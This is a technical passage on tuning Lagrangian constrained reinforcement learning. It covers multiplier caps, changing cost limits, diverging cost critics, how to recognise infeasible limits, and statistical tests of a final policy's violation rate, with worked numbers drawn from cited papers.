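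A cap on λ limits how much the running total can build up. Suppose η = 0.035, λ starts at 1, and the cost stays 20 above the limit for 100 updates before the robot learns to avoid hazards. Without a cap, λ reaches 71. If the cost then stays 10 below the limit, λ takes about 197 updates to fall to 2, and the robot earns little reward in the meantime. With a cap of 10, λ takes about 23 updates to fall to 2.

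The cap must still be higher than the λ that the task needs, or the cost will stay above the limit. Simsir and colleagues prove that if their multiplier never reaches its cap, the average recorded cost over N updates is at most

d + d(λ_max − λ₀)/(ηN),

where λ_max is the cap and λ₀ is the starting value. With d = 25, a cap of 10, λ₀ = 0 and 1,000 updates, the bound is 29.5 for η = 0.055 and 75 for η = 0.005. Every increase that the cap cuts off raises the bound. Both their method and SDLA use a cap of 10.

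*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses the same build-up, which it describes as typical when the limit is very tight and the first policy is unsafe. It replaces the running total with a weighted average of recent excesses, so that λ can't keep growing under a steady excess. But holding λ at a positive value then requires the cost to stay above d. If K_P and K_I add up to 0.5 and the task needs λ = 2, the cost settles 4 units above d. Because this error is small and constant, a margin suits it well.

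### Changing the limit during training

An engineer can also reach the training limit d gradually, as the ADRC method does with a target that starts at the current cost and smoothly approaches d. If the cost is steady at 60 and d is 25, the target after t units of time is 25 + 35(1 + rt)e^(−rt), where r is the tightening speed. At r = 0.1, the target is about 39 after 20 units and 26 after 50.

Zhang and colleagues removed this moving target in a test with PPO on the Racecar goal task. The share of training above the limit rose from 33% to 65%, even though the moving target had deliberately allowed a higher cost at first. A likely reason is that the multiplier never built up the excess that later sends the cost swinging. Fast tightening was also worse than slow tightening:

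| Tightening speed r | Above the limit, PPO | Above the limit, TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 29% |
| 0.15 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 39% |

The exact figures are uncertain, because the full method with PPO scored 33% in the ablation but 47% in the main comparison on the same task, where the standard deviation was 22 points. If the ablation also used five runs per version, the difference between 33% and 65% is about 2.3 standard errors.

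The opposite schedule starts with a strict limit and loosens it. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes this to reduce violations during training, on the hypothesis that a policy under a very strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. The paper reports that even a simple fixed schedule can improve both safety and performance. However, the cost may overshoot the new limit when the limit is raised. When Stooke and colleagues raised it from 10 to 35 in the middle of a PointGoal1 run, the derivative term slowed the rise in cost and reduced the overshoot.

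*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents an algorithm that plans with a learned model and inflates the predicted costs by a weight. It adjusts this weight, and so its caution, according to the costs it observes. With the weight fixed at 0 or 0.1, the policy often broke the constraint, and at 10 it failed to learn to earn reward. With an adaptive weight, the policy broke the speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes on HalfCheetah.

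None of these experiments compares the two directions on the same task. If training happens in a simulator, where violations do no harm, it makes sense to start with a loose limit, tighten it to d early, and hold it there long enough for λ to settle. On a real system, where early violations are dangerous, the engineer should start with a strict limit.

### When the cost critic diverges

Some algorithms train the policy to choose actions for which a critic predicts a low cost. Simsir and colleagues found that this can fail badly in SAC-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm of this type. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, every correct prediction lies between 0 and 100. In their runs, the critic's predictions fell to about −800, and the return collapsed.

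They say this happens because nothing stops the policy from favoring actions with ever lower predicted costs. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the policy chooses that action, and the critic then uses the same low estimate in its next training target. An error of −8 at every step adds up to −800 at this discount factor. A tighter limit is likely to make this worse because it raises λ, which makes the policy follow the cost critic more closely.

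Simsir and colleagues fixed the problem by preventing the predictions from falling below zero. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) restrict predictions to the range from 0 to d before using them to scale the reward. A floor at zero rules out impossible values but doesn't correct ordinary bias, so the engineer still has to check predictions against measured costs.

Inaccurate critics can also make the multiplier oscillate, according to Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*. They use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces λ for each action with

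max(0, λ + ρ(predicted cost − limit)),

where ρ is a positive constant. This works like a proportional term applied to every action separately. They report stable training and fewer violations than earlier methods. But Simsir and colleagues found an extra loss term in the published code that the paper doesn't describe, and without it the method learned nothing useful in their reproduction. The evidence for the augmented Lagrangian itself is therefore weaker than the headline results suggest.

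*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar quadratic penalty to stabilise a network that outputs a different λ for each state. Such a network can oscillate more than a single multiplier, partly because it tends to spread high penalties from hazards to nearby safe areas.

### Which checkpoint to keep

If the cost swings by 10 and the margin is 5, a run that stops at an arbitrary moment has a one-in-three chance of ending on a policy above b. The engineer can use a policy saved earlier in the run instead. A saved network doesn't change, so its expected cost stays the same even if λ was still moving when it was saved.

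The last checkpoint can be much worse than the best. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies that decide how long a controller can wait before it acts again, and one of its baselines uses a capped multiplier:

| System | Violations, best checkpoint | Violations, final model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.0% | 43.5% |
| Quadrotor | 35.4% | 59.4% |

The standard deviation for the final pendulum models was 48.6 points, about the largest possible for an average of 43.5%, so some runs must have ended with almost no violations and others with violations almost all the time. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best checkpoint had almost no violations, but many episodes of the final model ended early. The average constraint signal didn't reflect this failure.

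A sensible procedure is to save about ten checkpoints across the last full cycle of the cost, run each for 1,000 episodes without exploration noise, and keep the one with the highest return among those that meet the requirement. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of each average is about 1. Choosing a checkpoint this way can replace the part of the margin that covers the swings, but only if the requirement applies to the deployed policy and violations during training don't matter.

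### Signs of instability in training curves

Plots of λ, return, measured cost and predicted cost are enough to spot most of these problems.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| λ repeatedly peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost | Too little damping | Add or raise the proportional term |
| λ/(1 + λ) jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1 while return stalls | Gains too high for noisy batches | Lower the gains or smooth the cost |
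| Cost and return stay near zero while λ falls slowly in a straight line | A running total that built up earlier | Cap λ or tighten the limit gradually |
| λ stays at its cap and the cost stays above d | A cap that is too low, or an infeasible limit | Raise the cap and compare |
| Predicted cost is negative or far from measured cost | A diverging or biased critic | Add a floor at zero and measure the bias |
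| Runs agree halfway through but end far apart | λ no longer controls the cost | Test earlier checkpoints |

λ can reach its cap early in training without harm. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which fine-tunes a model that handles both images and text, λ rose quickly to its cap because the starting model was unsafe. It then oscillated while the cost stayed near the limit, and finally fell to zero as cost and reward settled.

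OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares runs by their largest violation and the share of training data below the limit. By these measures, PPO-Lagrangian oscillates heavily, and a PID update greatly reduces the extremes. Sampling noise also affects both measures, so it helps to smooth the cost curve first. Averaging ten batches at a time cuts a standard error of 6.7 to 2.1 but reduces a swing of 10 with a 63-update cycle only to 9.6.

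## Recognising a limit the policy cannot reach

When λ keeps rising and the cost stays above d, an engineer needs to know whether any policy could meet the limit. If none can, more training mostly reduces the relative weight of reward in the objective. Otherwise, letting λ rise further may be enough.

### How reward loses its weight

For the robot that sometimes starts inside a hazard, c_min is 6, so a limit of 4 is infeasible. After K basic updates,

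λ ≥ λ₀ + ηK(c_min − d),

where λ₀ is the starting value. This lower bound never levels off, in line with the unbounded dual problem in the theory. In software that divides the objective by 1 + λ, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ). The table shows that weight if λ starts at 1, η is 0.035 and the cost is already at its minimum of 6. The last row is the length of the runs by Spoor and colleagues.

| Updates | d = 4, basic update | d = 0, basic update | Either limit, Adam |
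|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 4.3% | 18% |
| 500 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 1,750 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The two limits share a column under Adam because the size of a steady excess hardly affects Adam's steps. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report two driving-simulator runs with first-batch excesses of 45 and 150. In both runs, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

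In theory, even a tiny weight on reward is enough to favour a policy that keeps pursuing goals. Suppose one policy leaves the hazard and drives to goals without touching another, and a second policy leaves the hazard and stops. Both cost 6, but the first earns more reward, so it scores higher at any λ. In practice, noise in the cost estimates easily outweighs a reward term weighted at 1%, and training moves the network towards whatever lowers the sampled cost.

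Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give the divergence argument for individual states. Their method trains a network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. They call a state infeasible if every policy starting there has an expected cost above the limit. In one of their examples, emergency braking, a car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so a start 8 metres from the obstacle is infeasible. In such a state the gradient of λ(s) is positive under every policy, so they conclude that λ(s) goes to infinity.

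The proof skips a step, since positive increases can add up to a finite total if they shrink fast enough. For a single λ, the missing step is easy to supply because the excess can't fall below c_min − d. But the learning rate must also stay large enough, and Ma and colleagues reduce theirs during training. They therefore need a finite threshold above which λ counts as infinite.

The threshold for λ comes from the gradients of return and cost. At the best policy under an active limit, the gradient of return equals λ times the gradient of cost, so λ should be roughly the ratio of their sizes. In the Safety Gym tasks, this gave a threshold of 2. In one episode, λ(s) rose above 2 while a moving block was in the robot's way and fell again once the block moved away.

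An infeasible state doesn't make a limit on average cost infeasible. If the car starts too close to avoid a collision in 2% of episodes and the limit allows collisions in 5%, a single λ can still converge.

### Negative limits in Safety Gym

CPO has no multiplier that builds up, but it responds more abruptly to an infeasible limit. It may update the policy only to reduce cost for the whole run.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 0.5 and 0. In their hazard tasks, the cost of a step is how deep the robot is inside the hazard, so it is never negative. With a limit of 0.5, both algorithms brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of 0, both kept a small positive cost even after converging.

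He and colleagues then tried cost thresholds of −0.1 and −1. CPO had almost no violations at −0.1 and none at −1, but it lost a large part of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved as it had at 0.

The limit of 0 was probably reachable. When He and colleagues later added a second cost to guide the robot, both algorithms ended with no violations on the same task. So the leftover cost at the limit of 0 came from a failure of training, and only the two negative limits were infeasible.

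Their explanation for CPO is that a negative limit makes it optimise only for the constraint. This fits the result at −1. The result at −0.1 is probably milder because CPO checks the predicted cost of nearby policies, and a local approximation can predict a negative cost. From a current cost of 0.5, it might predict −0.2 for some nearby policy, which meets a limit of −0.1 but not −1. Some updates at −0.1 could therefore still optimise for reward.

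The limit of −1 also explains why the lost reward didn't come back. Even a batch without violations is 1 over this limit. The same batch would meet a limit of 0, so CPO could take a step for reward again, though that step might lead back into a hazard.

### Why PPO-Lagrangian ignored the lower limit

According to He and colleagues, a negative limit applies "the relatively same penalty" to PPO-Lagrangian at each update. Lowering the limit affects the policy only by raising the Lagrange multiplier λ.

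With the basic update, the effect on λ is not small when the cost is low. At a cost of 0.5, the excess is 0.5 for a limit of 0 and 1.5 for a limit of −1, so λ rises three times as fast. But by then λ has usually been rising for a long time. Suppose that the cost is 10 for 100 updates and 0.5 for the next 100, with η = 0.035 and λ starting at 0:

| Update rule | λ, limit 0 | λ, limit −1 | Weight on cost, limit 0 | Weight on cost, limit −1 |
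|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36.8 | 43.8 | 97% | 98% |
| Adam | 4.0 | 4.4 | 80% | 81% |

Under either rule, the policy gets nearly the same objective at both limits, which supports their explanation for runs with ordinary settings.

This result depends on those settings, though. With the basic update and η = 0.001, λ would end at 1.05 for a limit of 0 and 1.25 for a limit of −1, giving weights on cost of 51% and 56%. Longer training also produces a difference between the limits. After another 1,000 updates at a cost of 0.5 and η = 0.035, the weight on reward would be 1.8% at a limit of 0 and 1.0% at −1. A cap on λ removes the difference once both runs have reached it. He and colleagues say they used Safety Gym's default settings, but they list neither a learning rate nor a cap for λ, and their plots show only reward and cost, so how large λ became is unknown.

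Violations may have persisted at every limit for a second reason. If a batch contains no violations, λ multiplies a cost signal that is close to zero. The update then follows reward, however small its weight, because the policy's optimiser rescales small gradients. The robot gradually cuts closer to the hazards until it enters one, and the penalty returns. He and colleagues don't test this, but it would explain why giving PPO-Lagrangian a cost signal before the robot enters a hazard helped so much more than lowering the limit.

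### Limits that were missed but may be reachable

Impossible limits are easy to spot when they are negative. With positive limits, a run that ends above d leaves the question open.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robot hands to play the piano. In one task, four hands play a 720-step piece, and the cost measures how far their total motor power exceeds an allowance. Xu and colleagues trained policies with CPO and with CUP, which first improves reward and then corrects the policy towards the limit. They used limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three runs of 5 million steps at each limit.

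Both algorithms' costs ended above the strictest limit. CPO also had lower returns and hit fewer correct notes at the two strict limits than at the two loose ones. CUP showed no such pattern, and its note accuracy was lowest at 144, the loosest limit.

This doesn't show that 4.32 is infeasible. Hands that stay still should use almost no power, so c_min is probably near zero. Perhaps 5 million training steps were too few, or no policy can play the piece within 4.32. A cost-only run would test whether the limit is reachable, and longer training would help to separate these two explanations. A limit copied from a smaller system can also be too strict. Under the same total power allowance and a limit of 14.4, four hands had more trouble than two in keeping the cost down.

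Tetteh and Fleming's racing task gives more clues about whether a policy can reach its cost limit. A car has to pass seven goals on a walled track with 200 barriers, and collisions add to the cost. They trained it with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adds a small bonus when an image model rates the scene as safe.

| Limit | Training runs | Final cost | Average cost over the last 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
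| 15 | 1 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 3 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| 35 | 1 | 49.6 | 46.5 |

Every run exceeded its limit. Lowering the limit from 35 to 15 reduced the final cost by 15.8, but the ten-update average by only 4.0. The average is more reliable because each of these two limits was tested with a single run, and it suggests that lowering the limit had little effect on cost.

The multiplier settings explain why. λ started at 0.001 with an Adam learning rate of 0.035, and no run had more than 50 updates, so λ could rise to only about 1.75. While the cost was above all three limits, Adam also raised λ at about the same speed in every run. In a nearly identical version trained with a limit of 25, λ averaged 1.26 at the end, which leaves reward with 44% of the weight.

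The limit of 25 was reachable, because two runs of PPO-Lagrangian without the image bonus ended at an average cost of 20.9. The slow multiplier explains why the three limits gave similar costs, but it can't be the only reason the cost stayed above 25, because those two runs had the same multiplier settings. The bonus or differences between seeds may have contributed.

### Policies that stay safe by doing nothing

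A policy can meet the cost limit and still fail at the task. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the two compliant racing policies, the average cost was 10.7, well under the limit of 25, but the average return was 0.055, compared with 10 for reaching a single goal.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the progress of policies from six methods. None reached the first goal, including policies trained with no limit, so the limit isn't the cause of the failure. Across the six methods, average cost rose almost in step with the distance driven, so a lower cost mostly meant that the car had moved less.

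An engineer would not have seen the problem from the return in the training log. For the version in the limit sweep, the logged return was 63.8, of which 63.5 came from the image bonus. Engineers should therefore record the original task reward separately, along with a direct measure of progress such as goals reached or correct notes played.

Sometimes a strict limit does seem to cause the inactivity. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* may provide an example, since returns on the push and button tasks collapsed to about 2 under a uniform limit of 20. But returns on these tasks are low anyway. In the first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues, the best compliant policies had returns of only about 3 to 5 at a limit of 25. The setups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the collapse look less complete.

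A heavy penalty early in training can produce the same behaviour without any cost limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. The standard agent learned to shuttle between two or three cells near the start until the episode reached its 100-step limit. Its early failures led it to expect low reward everywhere, so it stopped exploring.

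When Mani and colleagues included the distance to the nearest water in the agent's observations, the agent learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and reached the goal. It had been inactive because it couldn't learn this distinction from its original observations, so a looser limit might not have helped.

### Telling the cases apart

The easiest first test is to run a simple safe controller that needs no training for about 1,000 episodes. It might keep the robot still, or drive it straight out of a hazard and then stop. If the average cost is clearly below d, some policy can meet the limit, though perhaps not a useful one. If the controller's average cost is above d, the next step is to train several policies to minimise cost alone.

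A cost-only run can show that a limit is reachable, but a single run that ends above d may just have trained badly. Before calling a limit infeasible, the engineer should check that several seeds end above d by more than the measurement error. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.6, so a cost-only result of 6.2 is no evidence that a limit of 6 is infeasible.

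The other signals come from the constrained run and from a run without a limit:

| Signal | Infeasible limit | Slow multiplier | Safe by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Flat and above d | Above d, and still falling or close to the unconstrained cost | Below d |
| λ | Very large and still rising, or at its cap | Small, so reward keeps much of its weight | Settled or falling |
| Return | Often close to that of a cost-only policy | Often close to the unconstrained return | Close to that of a motionless robot |
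| Cost-only runs | All end above d | At least one ends below d | At least one ends below d, with a similar return |

Suppose the limit d is 15, the constrained run ends at a cost of 34 with λ = 1.5, and the best cost-only run ends at a cost of 3. The limit is reachable and reward still has 40% of the weight, so the multiplier is most likely rising too slowly. To check, the engineer can load the saved policy, fix λ at 10 and train for another 50 updates. If the cost falls below 15, λ was too small.

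If the cost stays near 34 even with λ = 10, the policy is probably stuck in behaviour that small changes can't improve. The engineer can instead start from the cost-only policy and add reward gradually. This may produce a robot that doesn't move, so the engineer needs to watch the return from the start.

When a policy does nothing, the most useful comparison is with the unconstrained run. If the unconstrained run also has almost no return, as on the racing track, the engineer should fix the task or the training before changing the limit. If its return is high, the engineer can raise the limit d for one test run, or start with a loose limit and tighten it. If the constrained policy's return recovers as soon as the limit is loose, the problem is probably the limit or the way the algorithm responds to it.

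The gradient ratio of Ma and colleagues is another check. If λ is 50 but the return gradient is only twice the size of the cost gradient, λ is far larger than needed to balance the two. The check is least reliable close to c_min, because the cost gradient shrinks there and the ratio grows even when the limit is feasible.

### What to do about an infeasible limit

Raising d is the simplest remedy if the required limit b leaves room. The Slater gap, which is d minus the cost of a known safe policy, helps to decide how far to raise it. The optimal λ is at most the difference between the best possible return and the safe policy's return, divided by this gap. If the best possible return is 30, the safe policy has a return of 0 and a cost of 6, and the software caps λ at 10, then setting d to at least 9 gives a gap of at least 3, which guarantees that the optimal λ is no higher than the cap. If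 b is 8, the gap can be at most 2, so the engineer needs a cap of 15 for the same guarantee. If b is below 6, only a change to the robot or the task will help, such as better sensors or a rule against starting inside hazards.

Making the cost denser helps when the limit is reachable but the algorithm gets too little warning. He et al. set the cost of each step to how much closer it brought the robot to the nearest hazard, or to zero if the robot moved away. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a good reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly, but its reward suffered.

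Small changes in the cost formula had large effects. In one version, moving away from a hazard counted as negative cost, which cancelled out the cost of earlier approaches, and neither algorithm eliminated violations. In another, every step toward a hazard had a cost of 1 regardless of distance, and violations almost disappeared, but much of the reward was lost too.

He and colleagues therefore automated the design. A network with 41 parameters maps hazard sensor readings to an extra cost, which the algorithm adds to the original one. An evolutionary search tests 50 such networks per generation by training both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each, then keeps and mutates the best 10%. With the winning cost and a limit of 0, both algorithms ended without violations on goal and push tasks with either hazards or pillars, and also with the Car robot. On Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because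 CPO never learned to earn meaningful reward.

The combined cost never fell to the limit of 0, and probably couldn't, because the extra cost comes from a sigmoid function, whose output is always positive. PPO-Lagrangian thus learned useful policies under a limit that was in effect infeasible. The constant pressure to reduce cost did less harm here than it did to CPO at −1, presumably because the robot could now tell from the cost which way to move before it reached a hazard.

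Reward was lower with the denser cost than without it, and the search took 54 hours on the group's machine, while one comparison on the same task took about 4 hours. A large enough hand-made buffer around each hazard also removed all violations, but with much less reward. The denser cost also changes the meaning of d, so the engineer has to measure the original cost separately.

Capping λ keeps the weight on reward from falling below a minimum, about 9% for a cap of 10. But once λ stays at the cap, the algorithm is training with a fixed penalty, and d no longer has any effect. For the robot with c_min = 6, limits of 4, 2 and 0 would then give the same objective. The software should report how long λ has been at its cap, or the engineer may wrongly believe that d controls the resulting policy.

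**Relaxing the constraint explicitly** makes the shortfall visible. The algorithm may exceed the limit by an amount z ≥ 0, for a charge that grows with z²:

maximise J_R − (ρ/2)z², subject to J_C ≤ d + z.

For a given λ, the best choice is z = λ/ρ, so the multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d − λ/ρ)).

As λ grows, the last term pulls it down, so λ settles even when d is infeasible. With d = 4 and ρ = 2, a run that settles at a cost of 7 has z = 3 and λ = 6, and reward keeps 14% of the weight. The operator can see from z that the policy misses the limit by 3. A penalty proportional to z instead of z² would simply cap λ.

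However, the policy also exceeds limits it could have met. With ρ = 2, the cost settles 0.5 above d on a task that needs λ = 1, so the engineer has to lower d by 0.5 to compensate. A larger ρ reduces this error but lets λ grow larger under an infeasible limit, and the right value depends on the scale of the reward.

If only some starting states are infeasible, separate multipliers can confine the damage to them. Under the method of Ma and colleagues, λ(s) grows very large where the robot can't comply, and reward keeps its weight elsewhere. They counted a test episode as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe:

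| Task | Method | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, button | Separate multipliers | 3 | 17.1 |
| Point, button | PPO-Lagrangian | 66 | 20.5 |
| Car, goal | Separate multipliers | 8 | 7.5 |
| Car, goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 11.0 |

The new method also uses a different base algorithm and applies the constraint to every feasible starting state instead of to the average over starting states, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of handling infeasible states separately. Ma and colleagues add that training can still oscillate and is sensitive to how the multiplier network is updated.

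## Checking the violation rate of the final policy

A policy can finish training with a good return and a cost near d but still exceed b too often. To check, the engineer has to freeze the policy, run it on new episodes, and count a violation whenever the episode cost exceeds b. Counting episodes that exceed d would give the wrong rate. For example, if d = 17 and b = 25, a policy with a cost of 20 in every episode would appear to have a violation rate of 100%, when its actual rate is 0%.

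### Why the training log is not a test

The library that Tetteh and Fleming used logs the average cost of the last 100 episodes. With 1,000-step episodes and 20,000 steps per update, those episodes come from five successive policies, and the last update changes the policy again after they end. Published curves usually also average over several training runs, which can make one dangerous run hard to detect among safe ones.

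Training also adds random noise to the actions, which many policies don't use once deployed. On a task where a car has to reach a goal among puddles, Tetteh and Fleming's version of PPO-Lagrangian with an image bonus had an average cost of 25.6 at the end of training, compared with 43.0 for the plain version. When they switched the noise off and tested each policy on 200 episodes, the costs were 32.3 and 34.2. The version with the bonus lost almost all of its apparent advantage and was no longer close to the limit of 25. In dense simulated traffic, the cost of plain PPO-Lagrangian rose from 41 at the end of training to 150 in the test, though the test also handled traffic differently.

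A policy can become more dangerous when it always takes its most probable action instead of sampling. For example, a policy that takes a risky route with 60% probability and a safe one otherwise would then take the risky route every time. The best policy under a limit on average cost can be such a mixture, so Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) test every policy both with and without sampling in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. An engineer who will deploy only one version needs to test only that one.

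### How many episodes are enough

If episodes are independent and each has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 4.95%. An engineer who sees no violations in 299 episodes can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. To conclude the same for 5%, 59 episodes without a violation are enough.

When some episodes do violate the limit, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose there are 3 violations in 300 episodes, a measured rate of 1%. The upper bound is the rate p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%:

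(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ + 4,455,100p³(1 − p)²⁹⁷ = 0.05.

The solution is p = 2.56%, at which the four terms are 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.28% and 3.35%. A result of three violations in 300 episodes is therefore good enough for a 3% requirement but not for a 2% one.

General-purpose bounds are much looser than the exact bound for rare events. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity between 0 and 1. With no violations in 299 episodes, Hoeffding's bound on the violation rate is 7.1%, about seven times the exact bound.

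A good policy can also fail a test that is too short. For a requirement of 5%, the exact bound allows at most 4 violations in 200 episodes or 38 in 1,000. The chance of passing depends on the policy's true rate:

| True violation rate | Passes with 200 episodes | Passes with 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 63% | over 99% |
| 3% | 28% | 94% |
| 4% | 10% | 41% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% |

With 1,000 test episodes, the engineer should therefore tune the margin for a true violation rate of about 3%, not 5%. With 200 episodes, even a policy with a true rate of 2% would often fail the test, and the extra caution would reduce return. In simulation, running a longer test is usually better.

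### Episodes, training runs and scenarios

A binomial bound applies only to the saved policy that the engineer tested. Training again with another random seed produces a different policy with its own violation rate, and running more episodes with the first policy doesn't bound that rate.

Suppose ten training runs end with average costs of 8, 11, 14, 16, 19, 21, 23, 31, 38 and 44. Their mean is 22.5, which is below the limit of b = 25, but three of the ten policies exceed the limit. An operator who deploys one at random has a 30% chance of getting a policy that doesn't comply.

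Real runs can differ even more. In Tetteh and Fleming's dense-traffic setting, ten runs of PPO-Lagrangian had violation rates from 16% to 72%, averaging 39.2%. They tested each policy on 50 episodes, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 15 points, so the true rates had a standard deviation of about 13 points across runs.

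Treating all 500 episodes as one sample gives a 95% interval of 34.9% to 43.5% for the average rate. For a claim about the training method, the right interval is the one based on the ten runs, 28.5% to 49.9%. Running 1,000 episodes per policy would reduce the standard error only from 4.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Training ten more policies would reduce it to 3.3, even with only 50 episodes each.

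With only a few runs, a method can also look more consistent than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to agree. Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration twice in dense traffic and got violation rates of 26.0% over ten runs and 36.8% over five.

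An operator who will deploy one saved policy and never retrain it needs to test only that policy. The spread between runs matters when an engineer compares two margins or expects to retrain regularly.

An average over different situations can hide a high violation rate in one of them. Bagci and colleagues tested policies in five scenarios of a planning task, with 200 episodes in each and a 5% limit on the violation rate. One policy had 39 violations in one scenario and none in the other four, so its overall rate was 3.9%, but its rate in that scenario was 19.5%. They therefore compute a separate bound on the violation rate for each scenario and each training run. A bound from ordinary test episodes also doesn't cover changes to the environment. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests policies under deliberate changes of this kind, with 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and change.

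### Choosing the best of many candidates

Tuning a margin or choosing a checkpoint produces many candidate policies, and picking the one with the lowest measured violation rate biases that rate downward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 8%, and the engineer tests each on 100 separate episodes. The lowest measured rate will be 3.4% on average, and there is a 98% chance that at least one measured rate will be 5% or less. The bias is smaller if all the checkpoints are tested on the same layouts, because their errors then tend to go in the same direction.

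Confidence bounds alone don't solve this. A policy with a true rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing the 200-episode test. With 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 41%.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of episodes and test it on another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten episodes to choose which checkpoint to keep from each of ten runs, and 1,000 more to measure its safety. Ten episodes are too few to choose well, but a poor choice doesn't bias the final measurement. The alternative is to use one set of episodes and divide the 5% error allowance among the 20 candidates. Each candidate then needs 117 episodes without a violation instead of 59, which brings the total to 2,340. A held-out test needs only 59 more episodes for the winner.

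*A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also freezes the chosen policy before testing it, but uses only 19 new episodes. If the largest score among them is M, the next episode has at most a 5% chance of scoring above M. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the test might have drawn, so it is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence in one particular policy. If the same test were applied to episode costs, a policy that exceeds the cost limit in 10% of episodes would still have a 14% chance of staying under it in all 19.

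Retesting raises the same problem. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), a policy that fails verification goes back for more training, and the guarantee applies only to the version that passes a new round. But if each of five rounds has a 5% chance of passing a bad policy, the chance that at least one does is 23%. An engineer can keep the total below 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance of error in the first test and halving it in each later one. With 1,000 new episodes per test and a violation-rate limit of 5%, this lowers the number of violations allowed only slightly, from 38 to 36 in the first test and 34 in the second.

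### Accept, reject or leave unresolved

In the tests by Bagci and colleagues, a policy passes with at most 4 violations in 200 episodes, which shows that its violation rate is below 5%, and fails with at least 16, which shows that the rate is above 5%. Anything in between is inconclusive, so a policy that doesn't pass isn't necessarily unsafe. Four constrained methods, each with three training runs and five scenarios, gave 60 results for policies taking their most probable choices. Of these, 52 passed, 3 failed and 5 were inconclusive.

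Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build such a test into training under a chance constraint. Their policy-gradient method applies a margin to the probability itself. If the allowed violation rate is δ, it trains towards δ − 2ρ, picks one of the policies from training at random, and tests it on new episodes. It accepts the policy if the measured rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ, and otherwise returns "unresolved". For one constraint and 95% confidence, the test needs

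2 log(40)/ρ²

episodes. A policy with a true rate of at most δ − ρ then passes with at least 95% probability.

In their example, an agent chooses between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states, and δ is 13%. With ρ = 0.35%, the training target is 12.3% and the test uses 602,267 episodes. The measured rate was 12.62%. Adding the margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, which is below δ, so the method accepted the policy. The true rate, which they could compute exactly in this small problem, was 12.60%.

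The test needed many episodes because ρ was small and the formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a requirement of 5% with ρ = 2%, the formula gives 18,445 episodes. The exact binomial test gives a policy with a true violation rate of 3% almost the same chance of passing with 1,000 episodes.

Lu and Yi's other method first estimates the transition probabilities, then considers only policies that would comply even under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. On a battery-control problem for a small power grid, it returned no policy in any of 60 trials with up to 1,000 samples for each state and action. With 1,500 samples, it returned a policy in 59 trials. A version that used Markov's inequality to limit average cost returned no policy with 10,000 samples and needed 20,000 to return one in every trial.

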